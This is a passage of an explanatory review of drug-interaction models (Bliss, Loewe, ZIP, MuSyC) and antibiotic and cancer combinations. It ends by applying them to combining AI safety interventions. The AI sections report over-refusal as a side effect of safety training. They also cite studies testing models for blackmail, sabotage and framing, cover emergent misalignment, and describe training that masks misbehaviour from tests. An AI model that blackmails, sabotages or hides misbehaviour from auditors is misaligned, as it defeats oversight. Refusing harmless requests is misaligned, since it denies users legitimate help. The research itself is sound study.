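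Loewe's reasoning can also give inconsistent predictions even when both drugs reach the effect. Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes (2019), in *Additive Dose Response Models*, explain that the exchange rate is constant only if the two dose-response curves are parallel on a logarithmic dose scale. For example, a mixture might contain a shallow drug with a Hill slope of 1 and a steep one with a slope of 3, each at half the dose that produces a 50% effect alone. Converting the steep drug into an equivalent dose of the shallow one gives a predicted effect of 38%, the reverse conversion gives 68%, and Loewe's equation gives 50%.

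Lederer and colleagues describe a cautious answer by Geary, who would treat any result between the two conversions as no interaction. In this example, that range is 38% to 68%. Lederer and colleagues prefer to average the two conversions. On two datasets whose combinations already had labels such as "synergistic" and "antagonistic", the average did better than both Loewe's equation and Bliss independence.

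### Potency and maximum effect

Yadav and colleagues designed ZIP, short for zero interaction potency, to combine the strengths of the Loewe and Bliss rules. It assumes that adding drug B raises the starting point of drug A's curve but leaves A's potency and steepness unchanged. For Hill curves, this assumption gives the Bliss formula. ZIP also fits smooth curves to the combination measurements along each drug's doses, and its score is the average gap between the fitted and expected effects. The smoothing makes the score less sensitive to a single bad measurement.

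In the ibrutinib screen, ZIP marked 74 of the 466 pairs as synergistic, while a score based on Bliss independence marked 338. The comparison unfairly favors ZIP, because its threshold was an excess of 5 percentage points, while the Bliss score had no margin for noise.

Yadav and colleagues also claim that the ZIP score of a sham combination is zero, which is hard to reconcile with their own formula. For the drug with a slope of 3, the formula predicts 21% and the actual effect is 50%, so a well-fitted curve should produce a large positive score. Wooten and colleagues list ZIP among the methods that fail the sham test. In the comparison by Asiaee and colleagues, ZIP scores correlated at 0.92 with Bliss scores and only 0.28 with Loewe scores.

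MuSyC (multi-dimensional synergy of combinations), the method of Wooten and colleagues, separates two kinds of synergy that Bliss and Loewe scores mix together. One drug may reduce the dose needed of the other, which is a gain in potency, or the two together may reach an effect that neither can reach alone at any dose, which is a gain in maximum effect.

MuSyC assigns every cell to one of four states: unaffected, affected by drug A, affected by drug B, or affected by both. The doses determine how many cells are in each state once the system has settled. Fitting this model to a grid of measurements gives separate numbers for gains in potency (α) and gains in maximum effect (β). An α of 10 means that one drug makes the other ten times as potent, so a tenth of the dose is enough. There are two α values, because A may change B's potency more than B changes A's. β is the gain in maximum effect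 as a fraction of the stronger drug's maximum effect. If the stronger drug can kill at most 60% of cells and the pair can kill 90%, β is 0.5.

Reporting these numbers separately can reveal effects that are lost in a single score. In a malaria screen, Wooten and colleagues found that mefloquine made halofantrine more potent against one strain of the parasite, while halofantrine made mefloquine less potent. In breast cancer cells, doxorubicin and MK-4827 were synergistic by Loewe's rule, yet MuSyC showed that the combination lowered both potency and maximum effect.

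They also identify a bias in Bliss scores that is unrelated to steepness. Bliss independence predicts that two drugs that can each achieve at most 50% will reach 75% together, a gain of 25 points, while two that can each achieve at most 90% will reach 99%, a gain of only 9. Pairs of moderately effective drugs therefore need a larger gain to match the prediction. In a large cancer dataset, these pairs' Bliss scores did lean towards antagonism, though by less than MuSyC had predicted.

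Wooten and colleagues also reject the sham test itself. Suppose a molecule has three binding sites and switches off only when all three are filled (a Hill slope of 3). In a sham combination, both vials contain the same drug, so the molecule switches off even if its sites are filled from both vials. With two different drugs, one drug may have to fill all three sites. In that case, two half-doses contribute 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25, while a sham combination contributes (0.5 + 0.5)³ = 1. The predicted effect is then 0.25/1.25, or 20%, compared with 50% for the sham combination.

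According to Wooten and colleagues, Chou and Talalay made a mathematical error at this step when they derived the combination index, raising the sum of the doses to a power instead of raising each dose separately. Wooten and colleagues conclude that passing the sham test should not count in a method's favour. Their argument is a good reason to doubt Loewe's rule for drugs that bind differently, but it is less persuasive for nearly identical drugs, where the sham combination is close to the real situation. MuSyC itself passes the test only when the Hill slope is 1.

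MuSyC also needs far more data than a single Bliss score. By its own formula, the full model has 5 interaction parameters for two drugs, 22 for three and 67 for four. Different parameter values can fit the same measurements almost equally well. *Ultrasensitive response explains the benefit of combination chemotherapy despite drug antagonism* adapts the method to three or more drugs and, when fits are nearly tied, chooses values that move potency and maximum effect in the same direction. This could miss a pair that really gains potency but loses maximum effect.

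*Preventing Preterm Birth*, a review of drugs that delay labour, reports that there is still no generally accepted guideline for choosing a no-interaction rule. Some laboratories calculate several scores and follow the majority. *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, a study of two plant extracts, calculates the Bliss, Loewe, ZIP and combination index scores and requires three of the four to agree. The Loewe score and the combination index both come from Loewe's equation, and Bliss and ZIP are closely related, so any three scores include at least one from each pair. But the study's "Bliss" formula adds the two results and subtracts the control. If the extracts separately leave 70% and 60% of cells alive, this formula predicts that 30% will survive both, while Bliss independence predicts 42%.

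## How drugs come to strengthen or weaken each other

A Bliss or Loewe score can show that two drugs interact, but researchers have to look for the cause in the cell or the patient. Some of the best-understood causes involve antibiotics, and doctors discovered one of them when patients died.

### Penicillin and the drugs that stop growth

Some antibiotics kill bacteria, while others only stop them from multiplying. Penicillin kills bacteria by disrupting how they build their cell walls, so it works well only on bacteria that are growing. Chlortetracycline stops growth by blocking protein production, so giving it with penicillin can protect the bacteria from penicillin.

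In 1951 Lepper and Dowling reported on patients with pneumococcal meningitis, a bacterial infection of the membranes around the brain. According to McHenry's *Antibacterial therapy. I. Some general considerations in regard to strategy* (1970), 30% of those given penicillin alone died, compared with 79% of similar patients given the same penicillin treatment plus chlortetracycline. Scheld and Sande's *Bactericidal versus Bacteriostatic Antibiotic Therapy of Experimental Pneumococcal Meningitis in Rabbits* (1983) instead gives cure rates of 79% on penicillin alone and 30% on both drugs, which would mean that 21% and 70% died. Deaths and recoveries are probably mixed up in one of the two accounts, but in both the death rate was 49 percentage points higher with the second drug.

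This is suppression, since the pair did worse than penicillin alone. It is less clear that the second drug caused the deaths, because McHenry doesn't say how doctors decided who got both drugs, only that the two groups were comparable.

A later trial at Los Angeles County General Hospital was less open to that doubt. All the meningitis patients received ampicillin, a form of penicillin, and every second patient also received chloramphenicol and streptomycin. Time's *Infectious Diseases: Trying Too Hard for the Fast Knockout* reported 5 deaths among 129 patients on ampicillin alone (4%) and 13 among 111 on all three drugs (12%). If the extra drugs made no difference, a gap this large would occur in about 3% of such trials. Because the doctors added both drugs at once, the trial can't show which one did the harm. Chloramphenicol is the more likely cause, because it usually only stops bacteria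 from growing, whereas streptomycin kills them.

A drug that only stops bacteria from growing may not cure meningitis, because white blood cells are bad at engulfing bacteria in the fluid around the brain. Scheld and Sande tested this in rabbits infected with one of two strains of pneumococcus. A low dose of chloramphenicol killed the first strain but only stopped the second from growing. It cured 7 of 10 rabbits with the first strain and 3 of 18 with the second. A higher dose killed the second strain too, and cured 7 of 11 rabbits infected with it. The experiment supports one part of the explanation for the 1951 deaths, because it shows that merely stopping growth rarely cures meningitis in rabbits. It didn't test whether chlortetracycline stops penicillin from killing, since no rabbit received two drugs.

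This kind of antagonism may do little harm when the immune system can clear the remaining bacteria. *Antagonismo entre drogas antimicrobianas*, a 1977 review by Bagnarello Monge, describes an experiment on infected mice that were short of white blood cells. Of those given gentamicin, an antibiotic that kills bacteria, 90% survived, but only 40% survived when they also got chloramphenicol. In mice with normal white blood cells, the researchers detected no antagonism.

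Pneumonia fits the same pattern, since white blood cells work better in the lungs. Ahern and Kirby (1953), in *Lack of Interference of Aureomycin with Penicillin in Treatment of Pneumococcic Pneumonia*, found no sign of the antagonism that Lepper and Dowling had seen in meningitis. *Bactericidal versus bacteriostatic antibacterials*, a 2024 review, cites an analysis of 13 pneumonia trials in which rates of cure, death and relapse were similar whether the antibiotics killed bacteria or stopped their growth.

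Ocampo, Lázár and colleagues (2014), in *Antagonism between Bacteriostatic and Bactericidal Antibiotics Is Prevalent*, tested pairs drawn from 21 antibiotics to see whether the penicillin case reflects a general rule. Strong antagonism was especially common when one drug stopped growth and the other killed the bacteria. But single bacteria filmed under a microscope responded to antagonistic pairs in many different ways, so slower growth is probably not the only cause of the antagonism.

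*Uncovering nitroxoline activity spectrum, mode of action and resistance across Gram-negative bacteria* (2025) reports that nitroxoline, at a dose that stops growth, made many antibiotics related to penicillin less effective against *E. coli*. The paper suggests slower cell division as a possible reason.

*Antibiotic killing of drug-induced bacteriostatic cells* (2025) notes that many treatments for stubborn infections still combine a growth-stopping drug with a killing one, often with some success, and that international guidelines often recommend this. It advises judging each combination separately instead of relying on the two labels. The rabbit experiment supports that advice, because the same dose of chloramphenicol killed one strain and only stopped the growth of another.

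### Correcting an imbalance

Trimethoprim interferes with DNA synthesis, and spiramycin slows protein synthesis. Each drug slows the growth of bacteria, yet bacteria can grow faster on both drugs than on trimethoprim alone. Bollenbach and colleagues found the reason in 2009, and *Improved network performance via antagonism* summarises it.

A bacterium makes protein with molecular machines called ribosomes, which take a lot of resources to build. When trimethoprim slows DNA production, the cell would grow fastest if it made less protein too. But it doesn't regulate its ribosome genes properly, so protein production stays too high. Spiramycin lowers protein production, which partly restores the balance between protein and DNA.

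Chlortetracycline protects bacteria by taking away the growth that penicillin needs. Spiramycin leaves trimethoprim's target alone and corrects some of the damage that follows.

Slower protein production can't by itself explain every case in which a protein-blocking drug suppresses trimethoprim. Erythromycin and spiramycin both act on ribosomes, and both can suppress trimethoprim in *E. coli*. *Uncovering Key Metabolic Determinants of the Drug Interactions Between Trimethoprim and Erythromycin* reports that erythromycin loses this effect in a strain that lacks a single gene, *crl*, while spiramycin keeps it. If slower protein production were the whole explanation, both drugs should still have suppressed trimethoprim in that strain.

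Two drugs that both block protein production can also interact, because production has several steps and slowing one step changes the effect of slowing another. *Mechanisms of drug interactions between translation-inhibiting antibiotics* compares a mathematical model of bacterial growth with measurements of 28 such pairs. A simple version of the model explained the results for 16 pairs, many of which interacted weakly or not at all. Adding the separate steps raised the total to 20 and accounted for the most striking cases of suppression. The remaining eight results probably depend on peculiarities of the individual drugs.

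### Opening the way and closing off escape

Enterococci are bacteria that can infect the heart valves. In laboratory tests they usually resist both penicillin and streptomycin, but McHenry reports that the two together have helped most patients with this infection. Streptomycin works inside the cell, where it makes ribosomes misread the genetic code and produce defective protein. Penicillin damages the cell wall, which lets more streptomycin in.

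Streptomycin and chlortetracycline both disrupt protein production, yet streptomycin can work in synergy with penicillin, while chlortetracycline can suppress penicillin's effect. Knowing which part of the cell a drug acts on is therefore not enough to predict even whether it will strengthen or weaken another drug.

Some drugs that help an antibiotic this way were designed for other uses. *Systematic analysis of drug combinations against Gram-positive bacteria* (2023) found that ticagrelor, which doctors prescribe to prevent blood clots, changes the surface charge of *Staphylococcus aureus*. This makes the bacterium more vulnerable to positively charged antibiotics.

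One cancer drug can strengthen another by blocking a response that helps cells survive it. Many cancer cells depend on a chain of growth signals that includes the proteins AKT and mTOR. Blocking mTOR can trigger a feedback that activates AKT, so the cell keeps receiving signals to grow. Adding an AKT inhibitor blocks those signals. Jaaks, Coker and colleagues (2022), in *Effective drug combinations in breast, colon and pancreatic cancer cells*, found that the AKT inhibitor MK-2206 was synergistic with each of two mTOR inhibitors in about a quarter of breast cancer cell lines (cells grown in the laboratory from one tumour). They suggest this feedback as a possible explanation but did not test it.

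Two drugs can also interact before either reaches its target. Bagnarello Monge reports that high concentrations of carbenicillin seem to inactivate gentamicin when the two are mixed in the same infusion. In some patients with kidney failure, normal doses of carbenicillin shorten gentamicin's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, by 25–75%. The bacteria are then exposed to less gentamicin than the dose would normally provide. A laboratory test on bacteria could easily miss this antagonism, because it depends on the patient's kidneys.

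### Which drug comes first

If chloramphenicol protects bacteria from penicillin by stopping their growth, it should interfere most when given first. Bagnarello Monge describes two animal experiments that fit this prediction. In dogs with pneumococcal meningitis, penicillin killed the bacteria quickly when researchers gave it alone, with chloramphenicol or before chloramphenicol. The results were significantly worse when they gave chloramphenicol first. In rabbits with infected heart valves, antagonism was greatest when chloramphenicol was given an hour before penicillin.

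An hour can matter because penicillin does much of its killing early. This may also explain some conflicting results in mice. In the early studies that found antagonism between penicillin and growth-stopping drugs, the antibiotics stayed at effective levels for only a few hours. Ahern and Kirby maintained those levels for two or three days and found no antagonism.

Synergy can also depend on the order and timing of the drugs. In 2012 Lee and colleagues treated breast cancer cells with a drug that damages DNA and another that blocks EGFR, a protein that passes on growth signals. In some cell lines, blocking EGFR well before damaging the DNA killed many more cells, but giving both drugs at once did not. Prolonged blocking of EGFR had changed the cells' internal signals and restored a self-destruct pathway that the growth signals had suppressed. This change took time, so an experiment that only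 gave the drugs together would have missed the effect.

Neither Bliss independence nor Loewe additivity accounts for the order in which drugs are given. Suppose 40% of cells survive drug A and 50% survive drug B. Bliss independence predicts that 20% will survive both, whichever comes first. If A followed by B leaves 10% alive and B followed by A leaves 20%, the pair is synergistic when A comes first and shows no interaction when B does. Testing this requires a separate arm for each order, and single-drug arms that match the timing of each drug in the sequence.

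### How common interactions are

Jaaks and colleagues ran one of the largest searches for synergy in cancer cells. They tested 2,025 drug pairs on 125 breast, colon and pancreatic cancer cell lines, though not every pair on every line, for a total of 108,259 cases. In each case they gave one drug at two fixed concentrations and the other at seven. They called the case synergistic if, at either fixed concentration, the dose of the second drug needed to halve survival was at most an eighth of what Bliss independence predicted, or survival at the second drug's highest dose was at least 20 percentage points lower than predicted.

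By this standard, 5.2% of cases were synergistic, close to the 4% that Flobak and colleagues found with a different threshold. The rate was 4.4% in breast, 5.4% in colon and 7.2% in pancreatic cancer lines. Most of the synergy depended on dose, since only 27.5% of synergistic cases met the standard at both fixed concentrations.

How often two drugs were synergistic depended strongly on their type. Traditional chemotherapy damages dividing cells in general, while targeted drugs block particular proteins. Two chemotherapy drugs were synergistic in only 0.9% of cases, compared with 3.2% for one of each type and 6.1% for two targeted drugs. One drug, navitoclax, appeared in about a quarter of all synergistic cases but only 5.4% of the pairs. It blocks proteins that keep damaged cells from destroying themselves, which may be why it worked well with so many other drugs.

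Targeted drugs worked together best when they blocked two different but connected signalling pathways. Pairs aimed at both the PI3K and MAPK pathways, which carry growth signals, were synergistic in 36.4% of cases in pancreatic cancer cell lines, compared with only 2.2% across all three cancers for pairs aimed at two points within the MAPK pathway. *A landscape of response to drug combinations in non-small cell lung cancer*, a 2023 screen of more than 5,000 combinations in 81 cell lines, also found that pairs outperformed their individual drugs more often when the two drugs targeted genes with closely related functions, though large gains were very rare.

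Some of these synergies are probably measurement errors. Jaaks and colleagues retested 45–59 of the most frequently synergistic pairs for each cancer type, and 61–76% of the originally synergistic cases were synergistic again, depending on the tissue. Many of the cases that did not repeat were borderline, and larger effects repeated more often. The repeat rate across the whole screen could be lower, because pairs that appear synergistic in only one or two cell lines are more likely to be chance results.

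In bacteria, the number of synergies and antagonisms found depends heavily on which drugs a laboratory selects and how it defines an interaction. In 2018 Brochado and colleagues screened almost 3,000 combinations in *E. coli* and two related species and found antagonism more often than synergy. The 2023 screen that identified ticagrelor tested about 8,000 combinations of antibacterial drugs in three other species. In *S. aureus* it found about ten times as many new interactions as known ones, including 150 synergies. It then paired 44 common non-antibiotic medicines with 62 antibacterial drugs. Many of these medicines weakened an antibiotic, which matters because patients often take them during an infection, but synergies were even more common.

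A lenient rule can make helpful pairs look common. *Efficacy of Antibiotic Combinations against Multidrug-Resistant Pseudomonas aeruginosa* tested polymyxin B with each of 13 other antibiotics on four strains, and the pair did better than the stronger drug alone in 39 of 52 tests (75%). The 75% is based on the highest single agent rule, so it can't be compared with the 5.2% from the cancer screen, which used Bliss independence.

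### From one strain or cell line to another

Most drug interactions in one bacterial species do not carry over to another. In the screen by Brochado and colleagues, more than 70% of interactions were specific to one species, and 20% differed between strains of the same species. All three species were Gram-negative, which means they have an extra outer membrane. Most interactions were also species-specific in the 2023 screen of Gram-positive bacteria, which lack that membrane. The synergies in that screen differed from those in Gram-negative bacteria because the two groups have different surfaces and take up drugs differently. These differences are a particular problem for synergies in which one drug helps another enter the cell.

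Even penicillin and chloramphenicol are not always antagonistic. *The interaction of penicillin and chloramphenicol against meningococci in vitro* (1979) found no antagonism in any of nine strains of meningococcus, another cause of meningitis. Doctors often started treatment with this pair before they knew which bacterium was responsible, so the combination could have harmed some patients but not others, depending on the bacterium.

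Cell lines from the same type of cancer can differ just as much. *In vitro bioactivity profile-driven discovery of drug synergies in hepatocellular carcinoma* (2026) paired the cancer drug panobinostat with briciclib and with thiocolchicine, testing 121 dose combinations of each pair in each of 11 liver cancer lines. A dose combination counted as synergistic if its ZIP score was above 10 and it inhibited the cells by more than half. The table shows the share that met both criteria in six of the lines.

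| Cell line | Panobinostat with briciclib | Panobinostat with thiocolchicine |
|---|---|---|
| Hep 3B2.1-7 | 32.2% | 41.3% |
| PLC/PRF/5 | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Hep G2 | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| HuH-7 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNU-182 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| SNU-387 | 3.3% | 24.0% |

A laboratory that tested this briciclib combination only in Hep 3B2.1-7 would have found a promising synergy. But in HuH-7 and SNU-387, more than 60% of the same dose combinations were antagonistic, with a ZIP score below −10. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the antagonism, because dose combinations had to inhibit the cells by more than half to count as synergistic, but not to count as antagonistic. Four other lines had no synergistic dose combinations of this pair.

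Testing many cell lines can sometimes show which kinds of cells a synergy will occur in. Jaaks and colleagues paired navitoclax with three drugs that block aurora kinases, proteins that cells need to divide. At least two of the three pairs were synergistic in 23 of 34 breast cancer lines from three subtypes, but in only one of six lines from the HER2 subtype. Six lines are too few to measure the difference precisely.

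The evidence is stronger for dabrafenib, which blocks the growth protein BRAF. In colon cancer cell lines, it was synergistic with two EGFR inhibitors only when the *BRAF* gene was mutated. Doctors already treat advanced colorectal cancer that has this mutation with a BRAF inhibitor and an antibody against EGFR.

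## What dose, effect and order mean when the intervention is training

Two drugs can be synergistic in one cell line and antagonistic in another, so anyone describing their interaction has to specify the cell line. In training, the language model corresponds to the cell line, but training changes the model, so the second intervention acts on a model the first has already changed. To apply Bliss independence or Loewe additivity to training, a developer has to decide what counts as an effect and a dose, and how to treat the order of the interventions.

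### Counting bad answers

Effect is the easiest term to translate, as the fall in the rate of a bad behaviour. Dividing the new rate by the old one gives the fraction that remains, and Bliss independence multiplies these fractions to predict the result of combining interventions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, on invented scenarios that tempt it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%, so 68% of it remained. Examples that gave more of the ethical reasoning behind the AI's choices lowered the rate to about 3%, so about 14% remained.

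The correlation r in Bliss's full formula is easier to measure in models than in cells. A researcher can't find out whether drug B would have killed a cell that drug A has already killed, so r usually stays unknown for drugs, but a tester can put the same request to every version of a model. The model in the earlier example gave harmful help on 200 requests before either intervention, on 100 after refusal training alone and on 60 after unlearning alone. Bliss independence predicts 200 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 30 for the two together. But if unlearning alone fixes every request that refusal training fixes, the better prediction is 60, and a result of 60 would not be a sign of antagonism.

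Choosing which answers to count is harder. Testers may count harmful answers or refusals, and a model can avoid both by answering a dangerous question with harmless general advice. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) trained Llama models on ordinary instructions and scored their answers both ways. Between the first and fifth pass through the data, the smallest model's share of harmful answers fell, while the share of requests it complied with rose overall. The extra training therefore made the model look safer when harmful answers were counted, but less safe when refusals were.

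Further training can also disturb a model regardless of what the training data contain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) checked for this by training models on their own answers to a set of questions, so that they went through training but learned little new. This damaged safety much less than training on human-written answers did. A model trained this way could serve as a placebo arm alongside the untreated arm.

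### Examples, steps and steering strength

Training has no standard unit of dose comparable to a milligram of a drug. The most obvious candidate is the number of examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 256 to 2,048 plain refusals. With the smallest set, the model complied with only 2–3% of harmful requests, which left little room for improvement with larger sets. But compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous kept falling as the sets grew, from 46% to 32%, 25% and 18%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise found that extra safety examples brought diminishing benefits and more refusals of harmless requests. At these doses, adding examples changes the side effect more clearly than the intended effect.

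Examples also differ in strength. When the training answers in *Refuse without Refusal* gave only the reason for declining, not the refusal itself, compliance with harmless requests stayed between 65% and 71% for sets of 256 to 1,024 examples. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the training sets that led to rates of 15% and 3% both contained about 30 million tokens (words or word fragments).

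Enlarging the better set to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%. Another kind of text, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, did equally well with 3 million tokens. In Loewe's terms, one token of advice was worth about 28 tokens of the scenarios. If neither kind of data changes the other's effect, a mixture of 42.5 million scenario tokens and 1.5 million advice tokens should also give a rate of 1%. The ratio might be quite different at another effect level, and measuring it there would take more rounds of training.

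How far training moves a model's weights depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, which scales each step, as well as on the size of the dataset. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that became misaligned on unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. The models mastered the coding task before the misalignment appeared. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) instead treats the share of incorrect training examples as the dose, and reports a sharp drop in performance and safety when only 10% of the examples are incorrect.

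Activation steering comes closer to a drug. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers called activations. To find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as refusing, researchers typically subtract the average activations on text without the trait from the average on text with it. They then add a multiple of this direction while the model is running:

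h → h + αv.

Here h stands for the activations, v for the direction, and α for the steering strength, which is the dose. Too much steering ruins the output. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that in a simplified model the probability of the trait rises along an S-shaped curve as α increases, much like the Hill curve of a drug. Most individual words instead become more likely up to some strength and less likely beyond it. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory.

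Some steering curves are less regular. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered one model towards five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, while strong steering produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour. A curve that falls and then rises may reach the same effect at two doses, but Loewe's equation requires a single dose for each effect.

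Steering strengths have no common unit either. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models away from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its main method worked best on Google's Gemma at a strength of 2,000, but some conditions on Alibaba's Qwen already degraded at 500.

Even within one model, the dose-response curve can shift with the setting. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models towards or away from refusal, both in chat and in an agent that uses tools. As an agent, Gemma needed 62% of the chat dose to reach half the maximum effect, while Llama needed 21% more than in chat. Comparing the settings at a single strength can mislead. In one Qwen model, the effect was ten times as large in the agent as in chat at one strength, but 16% smaller at another.

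Few interventions have a dose-response curve good enough for Loewe additivity. Pinto required at least five strengths that covered a fourfold range and lay on both sides of the midpoint, in both settings. Only one of the 25 sets of measurements from Pinto's previous study qualified. Curves for training are harder to obtain, because each point usually takes another training run. Bliss independence is therefore usually the more practical rule. Comparing interventions at strengths that achieve the same effect can partly substitute for Loewe's approach. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) does this to measure how much steering lowers a model's accuracy before and after compression.

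### Changes that stay

The body clears most drugs within hours or days, but a weight update stays until later training alters it. Steering is again closer to a drug, since setting α to zero removes it. Adding two fixed steering directions at the same layer gives the same sum in either order. Order matters for weight updates, because the second update depends on the weights the first one produced.

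Suppose a model has a single weight. A round of training A moves the weight halfway from its current value to 10, and a round of training B moves it halfway to 4. Starting from 0, A moves the weight to 5 and B then moves it to 4.5. In the other order, B moves it to 2 and A then moves it to 6.

The general formula uses two quantities. The gradient g is the direction in which a task's loss (a measure of its errors) rises fastest, and the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, shows that after one small step on each task the two orders differ by

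θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B),

where θ_AB is the set of weights after A and then B, and η is the learning rate. In the example, η is 0.5, both Hessians are 1, and the gradients at the start are −10 and −4. The formula gives 0.25 × (−10 + 4) = −1.5, which is the gap between 4.5 and 6.

Sweeney used the formula to predict which of two orders would give the lower loss on a third dataset. With DPO, the prediction was right 98.9% of the time after one step on each dataset but only 72.2% of the time after 20 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Real training runs often take thousands of steps, so developers can't rely on the formula to choose an order and have to test both.

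Much of the effect of order may be forgetting. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small image-recognition networks on two tasks, A and B, in both orders. The drop in performance on A after learning B was almost equal to the difference in A's final performance between the two orders. As Kwapong points out, this is nearly true by construction, because a network that learns A last ends up close to its best on A. If training on B alone has no effect on A's task, forgetting counts as suppression.

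The first round of training can determine whether the second helps or harms. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, and distillation, in which a larger model gives feedback on every token of the smaller model's attempts. Distillation alone raised accuracy on maths and science tests by about 10 points, to 29%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 38.5%, but distillation afterwards lowered it to 28.4%. This is clear suppression, though it concerns the model's abilities and not its safety.

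*SRFT* (2025) found another asymmetry. Reinforcement learning substantially improved models that had first learned from worked examples, but models that had started with reinforcement learning could then learn little from such examples.

Timing also matters within a single round of training, although it is hard to separate from dose. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began adding the same kinds of safety data at 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the later starts gave the safest models straight after pretraining, even though earlier starts meant more safety data. Dose alone can't explain this unless too much safety data does harm. With a generation method that avoids passages the model flags as harmful, starting at 0% worked best.

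A claim about two training interventions has to include their order as well as the outcome and the dose. As with drugs, each order needs its own experimental arm. Developers can also mix the two datasets and train on both at once, which needs another arm.

### Side effect, interaction and masking

When people say that one safety intervention interferes with another, they may mean a side effect, an interaction or masking. These are different claims and need different experiments.

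Safety training can have large side effects. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its safety training. The attacks' success rate fell from 11.5% to 2–3%, but refusals of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. A control arm showed that the attack examples in the training data, not the training process itself, caused the extra refusals.

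The claim that harmlessness training makes a model less honest describes a side effect, because it involves only one intervention. An interaction would mean that honesty training works better or worse when the model also receives harmlessness training.

Suppose a model answers 10% of questions falsely. Honesty training alone lowers this to 4%, refusal training alone raises it to 15%, and the two together give 8%. Refusal training does harm by itself, so the pair doing worse than honesty training alone doesn't prove antagonism. Adding the two changes predicts 10 − 6 + 5 = 9%, so by that measure the pair does slightly better than expected. Multiplying the ratios predicts 10 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 6%, so by that measure the pair does worse than expected. Bliss's reasoning can't tell us which prediction to use, because refusal training leaves 150% of the original false answers and a probability can't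 exceed 100%.

Masking affects the measurement. A medicine that lowers fever can mask an infection if a doctor judges the infection only by the patient's temperature. Similarly, safety training can mask a problem by hiding the signals a test is designed to detect.

A four-arm experiment can make masking look like a real improvement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of cases and a test catches all of them. Intervention A halves the misbehaviour. Intervention B doesn't reduce it but hides half of it from the test. The measured rates are 40% with neither, 20% with A, 20% with B and 10% with both. Bliss independence predicts the same 10% for two useful interventions that don't interact, but the true rate with both is 20%, the same as with A alone.

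Exposing this requires a second test that B doesn't affect. Kutasov and colleagues ran such a test. Training on scenarios close to their main test lowered the measured rate of bad behaviour but did not improve results on separate audits, and they warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect. The advice data did improve the audit results. The exchange rate of 28 tokens to one therefore applies only to the main test, where the two kinds of data seemed equivalent.

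### Pairs of interventions in both orders

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), by Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure how well different changes to a language model combine. The first version covered 310 combinations and the version published in 2025 covered 417. The interventions are unlearning; knowledge editing, which changes particular facts a model has learned; and compression, which removes some weights or stores them less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run. The main experiments apply ten methods to Llama3-8B and test the pairs in both orders.

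Each intervention has a success score S between 0 and 1. The first measure, order-free error, is the shortfall in the better of the two orders:

order-free error = 1 − max(S_AB, S_BA).

The second, order sensitivity, is the gap between the orders:

order sensitivity = |S_AB − S_BA|.

Both can also cover a range of doses. For compression, the dose might be the share of weights removed, which ran from 25% to 75%.

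The paper's text describes order-free error with a maximum, as above, but its printed formula has a minimum. Only the maximum fits the results. For editing by fine-tuning (ordinary further training) combined with GPTQ, a compression method, the order-free error for edits was 0.21 and the order sensitivity was 0.36. A maximum gives scores of 0.79 and 0.43 in the two orders, whereas a minimum would give 0.79 and an impossible 1.15.

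The table gives the edit success scores for five pairs that follow from the two measures. AWQ is another compression method, and LoRA edits a model by training a small set of added weights. Gradient ascent is a crude form of unlearning that makes unwanted text less likely, and gradient difference is also meant to preserve the model's other predictions.

| Editing method | Combined with | Better order | Worse order |
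|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | RMU (unlearning) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ (compression) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ (compression) | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning | Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| LoRA | Gradient ascent (unlearning) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Order made almost no difference when fine-tuning was paired with RMU, but it determined whether LoRA edits survived gradient ascent, probably because gradient ascent damages much of what a model has learned. Editing generally worked better after compression, while unlearning generally worked better before it.

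A test of general knowledge can miss these effects. When a model was edited with MEMIT and compressed with Wanda, the order of the two steps changed the success of edits by 0.24 but made no measurable difference to accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Neither measure tests for synergy or antagonism. Order-free error doesn't account for how well each intervention works alone, so a high value may mean that two interventions interfere with each other or that one is weak. For editing combined with compression, the order-free error on MMLU was always 0.40–0.42, probably because the model gets many questions wrong anyway. An order sensitivity of zero doesn't rule out an interaction either, since two interventions may hinder each other equally in both orders.

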